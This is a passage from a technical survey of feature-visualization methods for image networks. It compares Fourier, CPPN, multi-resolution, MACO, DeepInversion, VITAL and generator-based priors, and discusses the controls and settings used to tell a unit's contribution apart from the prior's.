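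When there are several peaks, the choice of variables can also determine which one the search reaches. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), by Mordvintsev, Pezzotti, Schubert and Olah, illustrates this with two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that each have to minimise $(v^2-1)^2$, where $v$ is the number itself. Each can end at 1 or −1. If they start at $x = 0.6$ and $y = -0.1$ and are optimised separately, they end at 1 and −1. Suppose instead that $x = p + s$ and $y = q + s$, with a shared part $s$, and the search adjusts $p$, $q$ and $s$. The slope is −1.54 at $x$ and 0.40 at $y$. Because $y$ changes through both $q$ and $s$, it first moves in proportion to $1.54 - 2\times0.40 = 0.74$. It therefore rises instead of falling, and with small steps both numbers end at 1, which is a different solution with an equally good score.

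The observations in *Feature Visualization* are less conclusive. The searches were still improving when they stopped, so pixel-space runs might eventually have reached the same images. The drop in high-frequency patterns without other regularisers fits both explanations, since a method that only slows the growth of fine waves also leaves fewer of them when the run stops. Olah and colleagues thought the preconditioned images looked much better and developed faster, but they cautioned that differences in settings make a fair comparison difficult.

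*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* has a somewhat cleaner comparison from style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. The method usually works badly with networks other than VGG. Switching from pixels to a scaled Fourier transform, with no other change, gave attractive results on a network where the method had previously failed. The authors suspect that checkerboard patterns in the gradient had been interfering. The result shows that the choice of variables matters in runs of practical length, but it doesn't show what an unlimited run would produce.

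A better test would be to take an image optimised in Fourier space and continue optimising its pixels directly, with no other regulariser. If noise appeared and the activation rose, the Fourier run had stopped before reaching a local maximum. If the image stayed clear, the Fourier run had found a local maximum that pixel-space optimisation usually misses. For now, it is safest to treat the number of steps, the learning rate and the optimiser as part of the regularisation, and to report them with the image.

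### High frequencies can still get through

Papers sometimes say that the Fourier transform itself removes noise. Zhu and Cangelosi write that $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)$ "inherently suppresses high-frequency artifacts", but their printed algorithm takes plain gradient steps without weights. Without weights, the transform only rotates the coordinates, so each step changes the image exactly as a pixel step would, apart from a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb. A search from the same starting image therefore gives the same pictures. Their program may include weights that the printed algorithm omits, and it also uses random transformations, but their images for the first two layers of a vision transformer still contain fine periodic dots and stripes.

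Using Adam without frequency weights could make the noise worse. It would change every wave by about the same amount, and three-quarters of the waves in an image have a horizontal or vertical frequency in the upper half of the range, so the steps would look like static.

With $w = 1/f$, fine waves can still grow, but slowly. Under a steady gradient, Adam takes 2,560 steps to move the finest wave as far as it moves the coarsest in 23. Sharp detail can also come from coarse waves. When a strong coarse wave passes through the sigmoid, it saturates at 0 and 1 and becomes a series of hard-edged stripes, which contain waves at three, five and seven times the original frequency. These higher frequencies are useful for edges, which is an advantage over blurring the image.

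Fel and colleagues used the 2017 method on a vision transformer to make ten visualizations for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, then compared their average spectrum with that of the training photographs. The visualizations had far more energy at high frequencies. Older networks such as VGG did not show this excess. Fel and colleagues suggest that the boost for low frequencies stops working in very deep models, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats the explanation.

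One possible reason is that a factor of 112 can only compensate for a limited difference in how steadily the gradient pushes each wave. If a transformer's gradient pushes the fine waves in a constant direction while the slow ones keep reversing, Adam will favour the fine ones. Nobody seems to have measured this during a visualization run.

### Networks that draw the image

Some parameterisations do exclude images. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour:

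$$(x, y) \rightarrow (r, g, b).$$

Running a CPPN on a grid of coordinates produces an image, and the search adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* used this method for feature visualization. *Fourier-CPPNs for Image Synthesis* (Tesfaldet, Snelgrove and Vazquez, 2019) describes that CPPN as having eight layers of 24 filters and passing each output $a$ on as two values, $\arctan(a)/0.67$ and $\arctan^2(a)/0.67$. With a final layer for the colours, the network has roughly 8,500 adjustable numbers, compared with 150,528 pixel values in a 224 × 224 colour image, so it cannot produce most images.

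CPPNs tend to produce smooth shapes. Neighbouring pixels have nearly the same coordinates and the activation functions are smooth, so neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Each weight also affects the whole picture, so large patterns appear before details. The finished image can be drawn at any resolution. Deeper CPPNs produce finer detail, so depth acts as a regularisation setting.

Tesfaldet and colleagues tested how this smoothness affects fine detail by having CPPNs reconstruct photographs of textures. The network left a patch of a honeycomb unresolved and smeared a tiger's fur. Using a CPPN to visualise a unit that detects fur could therefore blur the fur's texture, as a strong penalty on total variation could.

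Their own version outputs the strengths of a 10 × 10 set of local waves at each pixel instead of a single colour. It lowered the average reconstruction error, measured in the activations of a VGG network, from 160,000 to 107,000. Part of that gain may come from the larger output layer, which gives it several times as many weights. Where the CPPN would leave a flat area of colour, the new version can produce a repeating tile, an artefact that a reader could mistake for a texture the unit detects.

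### Sums of images at several resolutions

A picture can also be a sum of images of different sizes, all enlarged to full size. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use components $P_r$ from 1 × 1 up to 224 × 224 pixels and optimise them together:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

They apply this to CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into comparable lists of 512 numbers. They search for an image whose list matches a caption's, so the result visualizes the model's whole output rather than a single unit.

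The method works much like the Fourier weights. If enlarging an image copies each value over a block of pixels, each value in $P_r$ receives the sum of the gradients from $(224/r)^2$ pixels. When every pixel's gradient is 1, the single value in $P_1$ for each colour receives 50,176, while each value in $P_{224}$ receives 1. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel cancels within the larger blocks and can grow only through the finest components. With plain gradient steps, a pattern of frequency $f$ grows at a rate roughly proportional to $1/f$ if the sum includes every size, or $1/f^2$ if each size is double the last.

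The sum includes a full-resolution component, so it can produce any image with values strictly between 0 and 1. Like the Fourier parameterisation, it only changes how quickly different spatial frequencies are optimised. Fort and Whitaker also used short runs of 100 plain gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.2.

When Fort and Whitaker optimised pixels directly, they got adversarial noise. Random shifts, added noise and averaging over three CLIP models produced some structure, and including the multi-resolution sum as well produced coherent scenes. They report that neither the sum nor the transformations were enough alone. The shifts were large, up to 56 pixels in each direction, and each step used 32 transformed copies. Some CLIP models gave particularly bad images for no obvious reason, and Fort and Whitaker say they don't have a complete theory of why the method works.

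They also point out that the power spectrum of a generated image falls as about $1/f^2$, as it does in photographs. This is only weak evidence that the information came from CLIP, because the sum itself favours low frequencies in a similar way.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same method to alter a base image, with 8 × 8 as the smallest component. The base image already supplies an overall colour and layout, so a 1 × 1 component is less necessary.

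Fort and Whitaker's best pictures also depend on extra captions. They subtracted the image's match with the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" to stop CLIP's images from spelling out the requested content in letters, and added its match with phrases such as "octane render" to improve the look. That makes sense for generating pictures, but in feature visualization, suppressing the letters would hide the fact that CLIP responds to written words.

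## Priors taken from real images

The $1/f$ weights in the Fourier parameterisation are a rough summary of what photographs look like. Other methods take more from photographs, using their measured spectrum, the activations they cause inside a network, or a generator trained to imitate them. This makes the resulting images easier to recognise, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of an image came from the unit rather than the photographs.

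### The average spectrum

Fel and colleagues designed their method, magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO), to rule out the excess of high frequencies they had found in vision transformer visualizations. They show that excess as a pair of plots and don't put a number on it. MACO fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over ImageNet's training photographs $\mathcal{D}$, which is $r = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$, and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

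$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[L\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

The program computes $r$ once and can reuse it for every unit. The search has half as many variables as before and needs neither a penalty weight $\lambda$ nor frequency weights.

Fel and colleagues chose to optimise the phases because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Changing only the phases can alter an image a great deal. For example, the four-pixel rows 1, 0, 0, 0 and ½, ½, ½, −½ look nothing alike, but all four Fourier coefficients have a magnitude of 1 in both. The rows also have the same sum of squared pixel values (1) and the same sum of squared differences between neighbours (2, if the last pixel counts as a neighbour of the first). Both sums depend only on the magnitudes, so the L2 penalty and the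 squared-difference penalty would be constant across all the images MACO can produce, apart from small changes when a program squeezes the colours into their valid range.

MACO needs only added noise and random crops, whereas the Fourier method used ten transformations in the same tests. Each crop covers 25% of the image on average, and the program resizes it to the network's input size. Because the network receives only a crop at each step, a pattern raises the activation most if it appears in nearly every crop, which probably encourages repetition.

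Another problem with fixed magnitudes is that high-frequency waves stay at full strength even when the unit doesn't respond to them, and their phases are then more or less arbitrary. To hide this filler, Fel and colleagues average the size of each pixel's gradient over the whole run and make the areas with small averages more transparent.

### MACO's scores

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method on class logits of three networks, using 500 visualizations. They measured how far each visualization lies from photographs of the same class in the network's intermediate layers, and computed the FID. They also gave the visualizations to six other classifiers and recorded how often each chose the intended class. The last two rows average the results over these six classifiers.

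| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to photographs of the class (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 230.7 | 241.7 | 312.7 |
| | Fourier | 250.3 | 257.8 | 318.2 |
| Recognition by other classifiers (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

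MACO did better in every comparison, including all 18 pairings of a network with another classifier. But its FID was only 2% to 8% lower, and 500 images is a small sample for estimating how Inception v3's 2,048 activations vary together. The distances also depend heavily on the set-up, so only those from the same experiment are comparable. For example, the Fourier method scored 673.3 on FlexiViT in the experiment that removed transformations, instead of 1,815. In that experiment, MACO also reached a higher average logit than the Fourier method (5.12 against 3.22), so fixing the spectrum doesn't have to lower activation.

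If other classifiers also recognise the images, the images don't depend on quirks of one network. People may still be unable to recognise them, because classifiers trained on the same photographs can rely on the same patterns, including ones people don't notice.

MACO is the easiest method in this section to defend against the objection that the image's content comes from the prior. It uses the same Fourier magnitudes for every class, so they can't explain why one image resembles a shark and another a mushroom. The magnitudes can still add texture and contrast that aren't needed to activate the unit.

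Priors taken from real images can also prevent the search from showing what most strongly activates a unit. Fel and colleagues warn that a visualization may need an unnatural spectrum to reveal what a network has learned, including spurious features, and that such an image might score worse on their own measures. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to even stripes that cross the whole image in 20 cycles. The ideal image puts all its variation into one wave, but if power falls as $1/f^2$, that wave holds only about 0.015% of the variation in a 224-pixel MACO image. The search can line up waves of similar frequency to make a patch of stripes, but it can't fill the image with them.

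A natural spectrum also doesn't exclude adversarial patterns. Under the same assumption, waves above 56 cycles hold about 15% of the variation. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.2, these waves typically change each value by 0.08. That is 20 times the 1/255 change that raised the linear unit's activation by 5.9 in the earlier example. The search can arrange the waves' phases freely, so something else has to discourage adversarial patterns. This fits Fel and colleagues' finding that images became less realistic when they removed the crops and the noise.

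MACO's results can depend heavily on which units it maximises. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to make one image for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, maximising the summed activations of the six neurons that contributed most to the classifier's prediction. ResNet-50 assigned 92% of these images to the class it had predicted for the photograph, but a vision transformer did so for only 11%. When they replaced the neurons with sparse autoencoder features, the transformer's figure rose to 99% and ResNet-50's fell to 83%.

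The prior was the same in all four cases, so it can't explain the transformer's jump from 11% to 99%. But the test has a weakness, because each network judged images made to excite features that had already pushed it towards that class, and a high score doesn't require the images to show anything a person would recognise.

### Averages stored in the network

A spectrum describes pixels. DeepInversion, which Hongxu Yin and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses statistics of the activations inside the network instead. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel during training and store its mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ over the training images. DeepInversion raises the class score while penalising departures from these stored values in every such layer $l$:

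$$R(x) = \sum_{l}\Big(\|\mu_l(x)-\hat\mu_l\| + \|\sigma_l^2(x)-\hat\sigma_l^2\|\Big).$$

Here $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(x)$ are the mean and variance over the batch of images being optimised. The method also uses jitter and total variation and L2 penalties.

The method needs no photographs at run time, because the network already stores a summary of its training images. That summary covers all the classes together, so a batch of different images can match it as a whole. A single photograph of a candle wouldn't match it, and neither should a good visualization of "candle".

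In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found that DeepInversion's results depend heavily on batch size. They asked CLIP to choose among the 1,000 ImageNet class names for each image. It chose the intended class for 29.90% of images generated in batches of 64, but only 4.73% of those generated one at a time. Vision transformers usually normalise each image separately and store no such averages, so DeepInversion in this form doesn't work on them.

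As with MACO, the imported statistics are the same for every class, so the features specific to one class, such as candles, have to come from maximising the class logit. But a mean and a variance for every channel of a deep network capture far more about photographs than a spectrum does, because deep channels respond to things like fur and eyes.

### Matching whole distributions in VITAL

VITAL matches the full distribution of each channel's activations instead of only the mean and variance, and it takes that distribution from photographs chosen for the unit. For a class, it uses 50 random training photographs with that label. For a neuron inside the network, Görgün and colleagues cut the training images into patches and keep the 50 that activate the neuron most, with at most one patch from each image.

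The comparison uses a technique called sort-matching. Suppose a channel has four positions, and its activations are 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4 on the image being optimised and 0, 0, 3 and 1 on a reference photograph. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It sorts the reference activations, which gives 0, 0, 1, 3. If there are several references, it sorts each one and averages the results rank by rank.
2. It gives the largest sorted value to the position with the largest activation in the current image, the next largest to the next, and so on. The targets for the four positions are then 0, 3, 0 and 1.
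3. It computes the mean squared difference between the activations and their targets, here about 1.2, and follows the gradient that reduces it.

The program adds up these losses over the channels of about five layers, along with small total variation and L2 penalties. The losses would stay the same if the reference activations moved to other positions, so VITAL copies how often and how strongly a channel responds, but not where. This may be why it does poorly on objects whose parts need a particular arrangement, such as an ambulance.

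Sort-matching also discourages repetition. Maximising a whole channel lets a second eye raise the objective as much as the first. But under sort-matching, an image in the example with activations of 3, 3, 0 and 3 would have a loss of 3.25, because the reference has only one activation that high.

For neurons inside the network, matching activations alone would also reproduce whatever tends to appear with the feature. If a neuron detects beaks and most of its reference patches also contain grass, the grass channels will be active too. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the neuron's activation and distributes it backwards among the earlier activations that produced it. If a beak channel and a grass channel both have an activation of 3, but relevances of 0.8 and 0.02, the values to match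 in VITAL are 2.4 and 0.06, so the grass has little influence on the image.

As with the bird on the branch, the problem is to separate what causes the activation from what merely appears alongside it. Activation maximisation does this by building the image from scratch, but VITAL depends on the relevance scores, so any errors in those scores will affect the image.

VITAL's standard class visualizations don't use relevance scores. When Görgün and colleagues added them for the mushroom class "agaric", the image concentrated on the cap and its colouring, while the standard image showed more of the mushroom. The paper describes a trade-off between images that people understand easily and images that stay close to the network's reasoning, and the standard version appears to favour ease of understanding.

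### How much VITAL's scores reflect its references

Görgün and colleagues tested the methods on ResNet50, classifying each image first with the network itself and then with CLIP. For comparison, they also used CLIP to classify photographs that ResNet50 had classified correctly.

| Images | ResNet50 chooses the intended class | CLIP chooses the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100% by selection | 69.11% |
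| VITAL | 99.90% | 66.62% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.90% |
| MACO | 29.43% | 12.87% |
| Fourier | 21.30% | 6.73% |

Recognition by the visualized network means little on its own. ConvNeXt, another convolutional classifier, recognised 100% of the images Plug-In Inversion generated from it, but CLIP recognised only 1.97% of them. In this respect they resemble the fooling images of 2014. CLIP is a better test because it was not used to make the images. Its recognition rate for VITAL's images is within three percentage points of its rate for real photographs, and far higher than its rate for any other method's images.

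MACO's 29.43% is surprisingly low, since Fel and colleagues found that other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of its ResNetV2 images. The two groups used different versions of ResNet and different optimisers. Image size also matters. In the VITAL tests, ResNet50 recognised only 2.10% of MACO's images when they were 1,024 pixels instead of 224. A better-tuned MACO might narrow the gap in the table, but probably wouldn't close it.

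The larger difficulty is that VITAL uses photographs of the class. According to the loss given in the paper, the standard class version never maximises the class logit. The ResNet50 layers it matches all come before the layer that computes the logits, and the class affects the result only through the choice of reference photographs. Scrambling the weights of the "candle" logit would therefore not change the candle image that VITAL produces.

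Its class images therefore show which activations inside the network are typical of candle photographs, which isn't the same as showing what raises the candle logit. The network's 99.90% shows that typical activations are enough for it to choose the class, as we would expect of a network that classifies candle photographs well.

CLIP's 66.62% doesn't settle the matter either, because a random photograph of the class, with no optimisation, would score about 69% on the same test. On the transformer ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's images slightly more often than the photographs (68.17% against 64.78%), perhaps because averaging 50 references removes what is unusual about each one. Fel and colleagues left methods with learned priors out of their comparison because such priors inevitably improve scores that reward closeness to photographs, and the same reasoning applies to VITAL.

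This problem is worse for VITAL's FID. Görgün and colleagues computed it from the activations of ResNet50's second-to-last layer, close to where VITAL had matched the activations of photographs. They acknowledge that the score is aligned with their objective. VITAL scored 58.79 and DeepInversion 35.76, compared with 360.74 for MACO and 422.44 for Fourier.

One test on 90 neurons inside ResNet50 compared the activations on generated images with those on the 50 photographs that activate each neuron most. A score of 0.5 means that the neuron responds about equally strongly to both. VITAL scored 0.56, Fourier 0.31 and MACO 0.26. Fourier and MACO are built to maximise activation, so their low scores are odd and suggest that their transformations and limits on the spectrum held the activations down considerably in these runs. This result is more informative than the class scores because VITAL's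 relevance-weighted images depend on the neuron itself, but VITAL's references are also patches chosen for their high activation.

### Evidence from VITAL's reference sets

Görgün and colleagues varied the references in an appendix, which partly answers this objection. When the reference photographs came from the test set instead of the training set, CLIP's score fell only from 66.62% to 61.63%. VITAL also worked with CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, where CLIP recognised 78.30% of VITAL's images and 85.47% of the photographs. These results make it unlikely that the method depends on images the network has memorised. The references were still photographs of the right class, though, so the results don't show whether the content comes from them.

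Next, they contaminated the references with photographs from outside the class:

| Photographs from outside the class | ResNet50 chooses the intended class | CLIP chooses the intended class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.90% | 66.62% | 58.79 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 61.03% | 72.73 |
| 10 | 99.83% | 56.20% | 86.73 |
| 20 | 99.93% | 47.30% | 113.30 |

Görgün and colleagues correctly emphasise that the images remain far more stable than those of earlier methods. But we would also see the decline in the CLIP column if the references supplied most of the recognisable content. The correct class still had the most photographs in every set, so the experiment doesn't show whether the references or the unit would have more influence on the image if the two corresponded to different classes.

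Their closest result to a full mismatch is a preliminary finding, reported without numbers. When they drew references at random, regardless of the class or the neuron's activation, the images lost coherence and gave no meaningful insight. They take this as a reason to choose references carefully. The loss implies the same for class images, because with random references the objective no longer depends on the class.

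VITAL needs few reference photographs. With five per class, CLIP recognised 57.60% of VITAL's images, and the score levelled off at about 50 photographs. This makes the method practical, but it also shows how much a few photographs can contribute to the images.

### Searching through a generator

A generator takes the most from real images, because it learns to produce pictures by training on the whole training set. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* used a generator $G$ that turns a code $y$ of 4,096 numbers into a picture. To train it, Dosovitskiy and Brox ran ImageNet photographs through CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and recorded the activations of its first fully connected layer. They trained $G$ to rebuild each photograph from those activations, matching the original in both its pixels and its CaffeNet activations. They also trained $G$ to produce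 pictures that a second network would classify as real, while that network was learning to tell generated pictures from real ones.

To visualize a unit with activation $\Phi_h$, the search adjusts only the code:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y}\; \Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda\|y\|, \qquad \lambda = 0.005.$$

The gradient passes back through the visualized network to the pixels, then through the generator to the code. A fine pattern in the pixel gradient has no effect if no change in the code could produce it. The program also keeps each number in the code between 0 and three standard deviations of that number's values on real photographs, which improved the pictures considerably.

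Unlike the Fourier weights, the generator excludes nearly all images, including most kinds of static, because its 4,096 input numbers can't independently set the 154,587 values of a 227 × 227 colour picture. This was also the first method whose class images looked almost real.

The paper reports no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was. The researchers therefore chose by eye the settings that gave the best-looking images, so their taste became part of the prior.

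### Testing the generator on altered classes

Unlike most work in this area, *Synthesizing the preferred inputs* directly tests whether the pictures reflect what activates the neurons or what the generator tends to produce. The test used three new networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each trained on 2,000 classes. Half were the ordinary ImageNet classes. The other half contained the same photographs after one of three changes: cut into quarters and reassembled in random order, recoloured by swapping the colour channels, or blurred.

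They then visualized both halves with the original generator, trained only on ordinary photographs. The units for ordinary classes gave coherent, naturally coloured, sharp images. The units for altered classes gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. Since the generator was the same for both halves, the differences had to come from the units.

This well-designed test shows that optimising for a unit can override the generator's tendencies in layout, colour and sharpness. It doesn't rule out the generator adding details where the two don't conflict. If branches don't affect the activation of a unit for an ordinary bird class, the generator could add a branch to the unit's picture and the test would not detect it. The researchers also judged the results by eye.

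A second experiment examined classes whose visualizations didn't show the whole object, such as a school bus off to one side or a tabby cat reduced to fur. Only 2% of the school bus photographs and 3% of the tabby photographs showed the object in a standard pose, compared with 31% for table lamps, which the generator drew well. The researchers moved the standard views from five such classes into new, separate classes and trained a network on the enlarged set. Visualizations of the new units showed whole buses and standing terriers. The missing wheels and legs in the original visualizations therefore reflected the training photographs of those classes. The generator could draw these parts but had not added them.

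But the generator sometimes leaves out what a unit detects. According to the paper, it renders the faces of people and animals badly, so its picture of a face-detecting neuron may be misleading. Image quality was also lower for GoogLeNet, and lower still for ResNet, even though both classify ImageNet more accurately than CaffeNet. The researchers suspect that the generator works best for networks similar to the one whose activations it learned to invert, although the other networks' greater depth may also weaken the gradient. Either way, a clearer picture from CaffeNet than from ResNet doesn't mean that CaffeNet has clearer features.

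### Separate terms for the prior and the unit

Gradient ascent through the generator also tended to return nearly the same picture from every starting point. For the thistle-like plant "cardoon", it drew close-ups of one or a few flowers on a green background, like the nine photographs that activate the unit most and unlike the varied photographs in the class. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this with an update that has a separate term for each influence:

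$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1\,\nabla_x \log p(x) + \epsilon_2\,\nabla_x \log P(c\mid x) + \epsilon_3\,n.$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the change to the image in one step, $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the image, and $n$ is random noise.

The $\epsilon_1$ term moves the image towards a realistic image of any class. The $\epsilon_2$ term moves it towards the chosen class $c$, and the noise helps the search explore different images. Setting $(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2,\epsilon_3)$ to $(0,1,0)$ gives the unregularised search. An L2 penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with no added noise.

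No one can compute $p(x)$ for photographs, but a denoising network can estimate its gradient. If $R(x)$ is what the network returns after learning to remove noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) \approx \frac{R(x)-x}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose, for example, that the data are single numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The true gradient of the log density at $x = 2$ is −2. With noise variance $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the best denoiser returns 2/1.01 ≈ 1.980, and the formula gives (1.980 − 2)/0.01 ≈ −1.98. The formula works because the denoiser moves the input towards more probable values, and its correction divided by $\sigma^2$ approximates the gradient.

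Denoising pixels directly gave a poor model of photographs and explored the space of images slowly, so Nguyen and colleagues applied the same update to the generator's code. In their best version, two networks they already had serve as the denoiser. The generator draws an image from the code, and the encoder turns that image back into a code. This produced more varied and realistic images. If $\epsilon_1$ is too large, the images become generic and lose the features of their class.

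They also used the method on a neuron in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer that earlier work had identified as a face detector. It produced human faces, dog faces, and things that barely resemble faces, such as the windows of a house. All of these images activate the neuron, so their variety is evidence about what it responds to. But the set will lack any kind of activating image that the generator can't produce.

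The same limitation appeared when they replaced the classifier with a captioning network. The method produced poor images of people and giraffes, which were not categories in the generator's training set. Some other images were unrecognisable but still scored highly for their captions, so even a strong learned prior doesn't always prevent fooling images.

A denoising network is also the core of a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Such a model can supply the $\epsilon_1$ term at a series of noise levels, with the gradient of any unit added at each step. Görgün and colleagues see diffusion models as a promising route to photorealistic visualizations, but warn that they could introduce artefacts and make the images less faithful to the network. There is no mathematical reason to expect this problem to shrink, because a model that can draw almost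 anything convincingly can also add convincing details that don't affect the unit's activation.

### Controls that separate the unit from the prior

Fel and colleagues argue that a generative prior makes it impossible to separate the network's contribution from the prior's. That seems too strong, because the altered-class experiment separated them for three properties. Separating them requires a comparison in which either the unit or the prior changes and the other stays fixed, so inspecting a finished image is not enough.

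For VITAL, the most informative comparison would pair the references of one class with the unit of another, for example candle photographs with the zebra unit. An independent model such as CLIP could then be used to test whether the image looks more like a candle or a zebra. The standard class version will produce a candle, because its loss does not include the zebra logit. The result with relevance scores is uncertain, so that version would be worth testing. Any stripes would have to come from the network, while a candle would show that the relevance scores affect the image less than the method requires.

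With MACO, a researcher could similarly replace the ImageNet spectrum with the average spectrum of street scenes or printed text and repeat the search for the same unit. Features that appear under all three spectra are unlikely to come from the prior.

Visualizations made with a generator need a random control. The researcher runs the same search, with the same generator and number of steps, for a random direction in activation space or for a unit in an untrained network. A generator trained on ImageNet might produce something like a dog even for the untrained unit, because it can produce little other than what appears in ImageNet photographs. If people label these control images as confidently as the real visualizations, a recognisable picture is no evidence that the unit has learned a recognisable feature.

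Setting $\epsilon_2$ to zero in the plug-and-play update shows what images the prior produces without a unit's gradient. This is only a partial control in the versions with a generator, because the unit's gradient also passes through $G$.

A simpler test works for a single doubtful detail. If a generated bird sits on a branch, the researcher can paint out the branch and run the network again. A large drop in the unit's activation would suggest that the branch matters, and no change would suggest that it came from the generator's prior. The painted patch can itself affect the activation, so it helps to paint out an equally large piece of background too and compare the two drops.

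## Choosing settings for a given layer and network

Researchers usually combine several of these remedies, and each has at least one setting. No formula gives the right combination for a new layer or network, so people try different settings and look at the images. If someone adjusts ten settings until a picture looks right, the picture may reflect the settings more than the unit.

*Probing the Probes* avoids part of this problem by using Lucent's default transformations throughout. It compares two ways of finding a direction for each of six concepts. Because both use the same settings, the settings can't explain any difference between the two sets of images. The defaults are a sensible start for an ordinary image classifier, but they may not suit other kinds of network.

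### The order of tuning

When the defaults fail, a workable order is:

1. Visualize a few channels in an early layer with almost no restraint. If even these images are noisy, suspect a mistake in the program.
2. Run the target unit on real images and record its usual range and its maximum.
3. Visualize the target unit from about five random seeds, still with almost no restraint, and keep the images for comparison.
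4. Add frequency weights to the image or the gradient. They come first because they leave the optima where they are.
5. Add small random transformations and then penalties, one at a time. Try about four strengths of each, including zero, on several units.
6. After each change, run the finished image through the network without transformations and record its activation beside the range from step 2.
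7. Remove each restraint in turn from the final recipe, and drop any that makes no difference.

The last step matters because tuning one restraint at a time can miss interactions. A penalty that helped at first may become unnecessary once the transformations are in place. Trying every combination would avoid this, but five restraints at four strengths each would need 4⁵ = 1,024 runs per unit, compared with 20 if the researcher varies them separately. At a minute per run, the 1,024 runs would take about 17 hours for one unit and one seed.

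Szokalski and Modrzejewski followed much of this order in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (May 2026) and published the results of every comparison. Their early-layer images were clear without the full set of regularisers, which they attribute to the gradient passing through fewer convolutions. The later layer they wanted to study was much harder to visualise.

### Set-up of the diffusion-model study

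Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates a compressed image called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels. Szokalski and Modrzejewski optimised the latent directly. Backpropagating through the decoder as well was about ten times slower, and the decoder's convolutions would have added checkerboard patterns.

They used a version of the model fine-tuned on pictures in many artistic styles, and chose an attention layer for which other researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One variant of the method maximises the layer's raw channels, and the other maximises its SAE features.

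The model removes noise over 1,000 time steps, and a unit may respond to different things early and late. For each unit, they picked up to three time steps at which it was most often among the 20 strongest, and made a separate visualization for each. At intermediate time steps the network also expects a noisy input, so they tested mixing fresh noise $\epsilon$ into the latent $z$ at every optimisation step:

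$$z_{\text{noise}} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

The model's training fixes $\bar\alpha_t$ for each time step $t$. If $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the latent keeps half its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.87.

Most latent values lie between −3 and 3, and the decoder produces oversaturated, overexposed pictures when values leave this range. Szokalski and Modrzejewski therefore introduced two penalties. The range penalty averages the squared excess beyond 3, so a value of 5 contributes 4 and a value of 2 contributes nothing. The moment penalty is $|\text{mean}(z)| + |\text{sd}(z) - 1|$, which keeps the latent's mean near 0 and its standard deviation near 1.

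They ended up with these settings:

| Setting | Raw channels | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Steering strength for the starting image | 50 | 500 |
| Weight of the total variation penalty | 0.5 | 0 |
| Width of the gradient blur | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weight of the moment penalty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight of the range penalty | 0.5 | Same |
| Random transformations | Jitter of 1, rotation of 5°, scale of 1.1 | Same |
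| Length of the run | 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.05 | Same |
| Spectral filtering of the gradient | On | Same |
| Matched noise | Chosen for each unit | Same |

The jitter is measured in latent positions, and each position in Stable Diffusion 1.5 covers a block of 8 × 8 pixels, so a jitter of 1 moves the picture by about 8 pixels. The strongest jitter tested, 16, moves it by 128 pixels, a quarter of the width of a standard 512-pixel picture. Anyone copying these values to a pixel-based method would have to convert them.

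### Effects of each setting

Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared most settings on six raw channels and six SAE features. Spectral filtering, which divides each wave of the gradient by its frequency, gave better images for seven of the twelve units and made no clear difference for four. The remaining unit was a raw channel whose colours looked washed out with the filter on.

The raw channels and the SAE features needed different smoothing. A light total variation penalty helped most raw channels, although it erased the fine feathery texture of one. Four of the six SAE features looked best with no such penalty, and stronger penalties made the images nearly uniform. Blurring the gradient also helped most raw channels, but harmed four SAE features and made no difference to the other two.

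Scale may be part of the explanation. In the examples with reported activations, raw channels reached higher values than SAE features, so a penalty with a weight of 0.5 is smaller relative to their activations. But gradient blurring has no weight to balance against the activation, and it harmed the SAE features too, so scale can't be the whole explanation.

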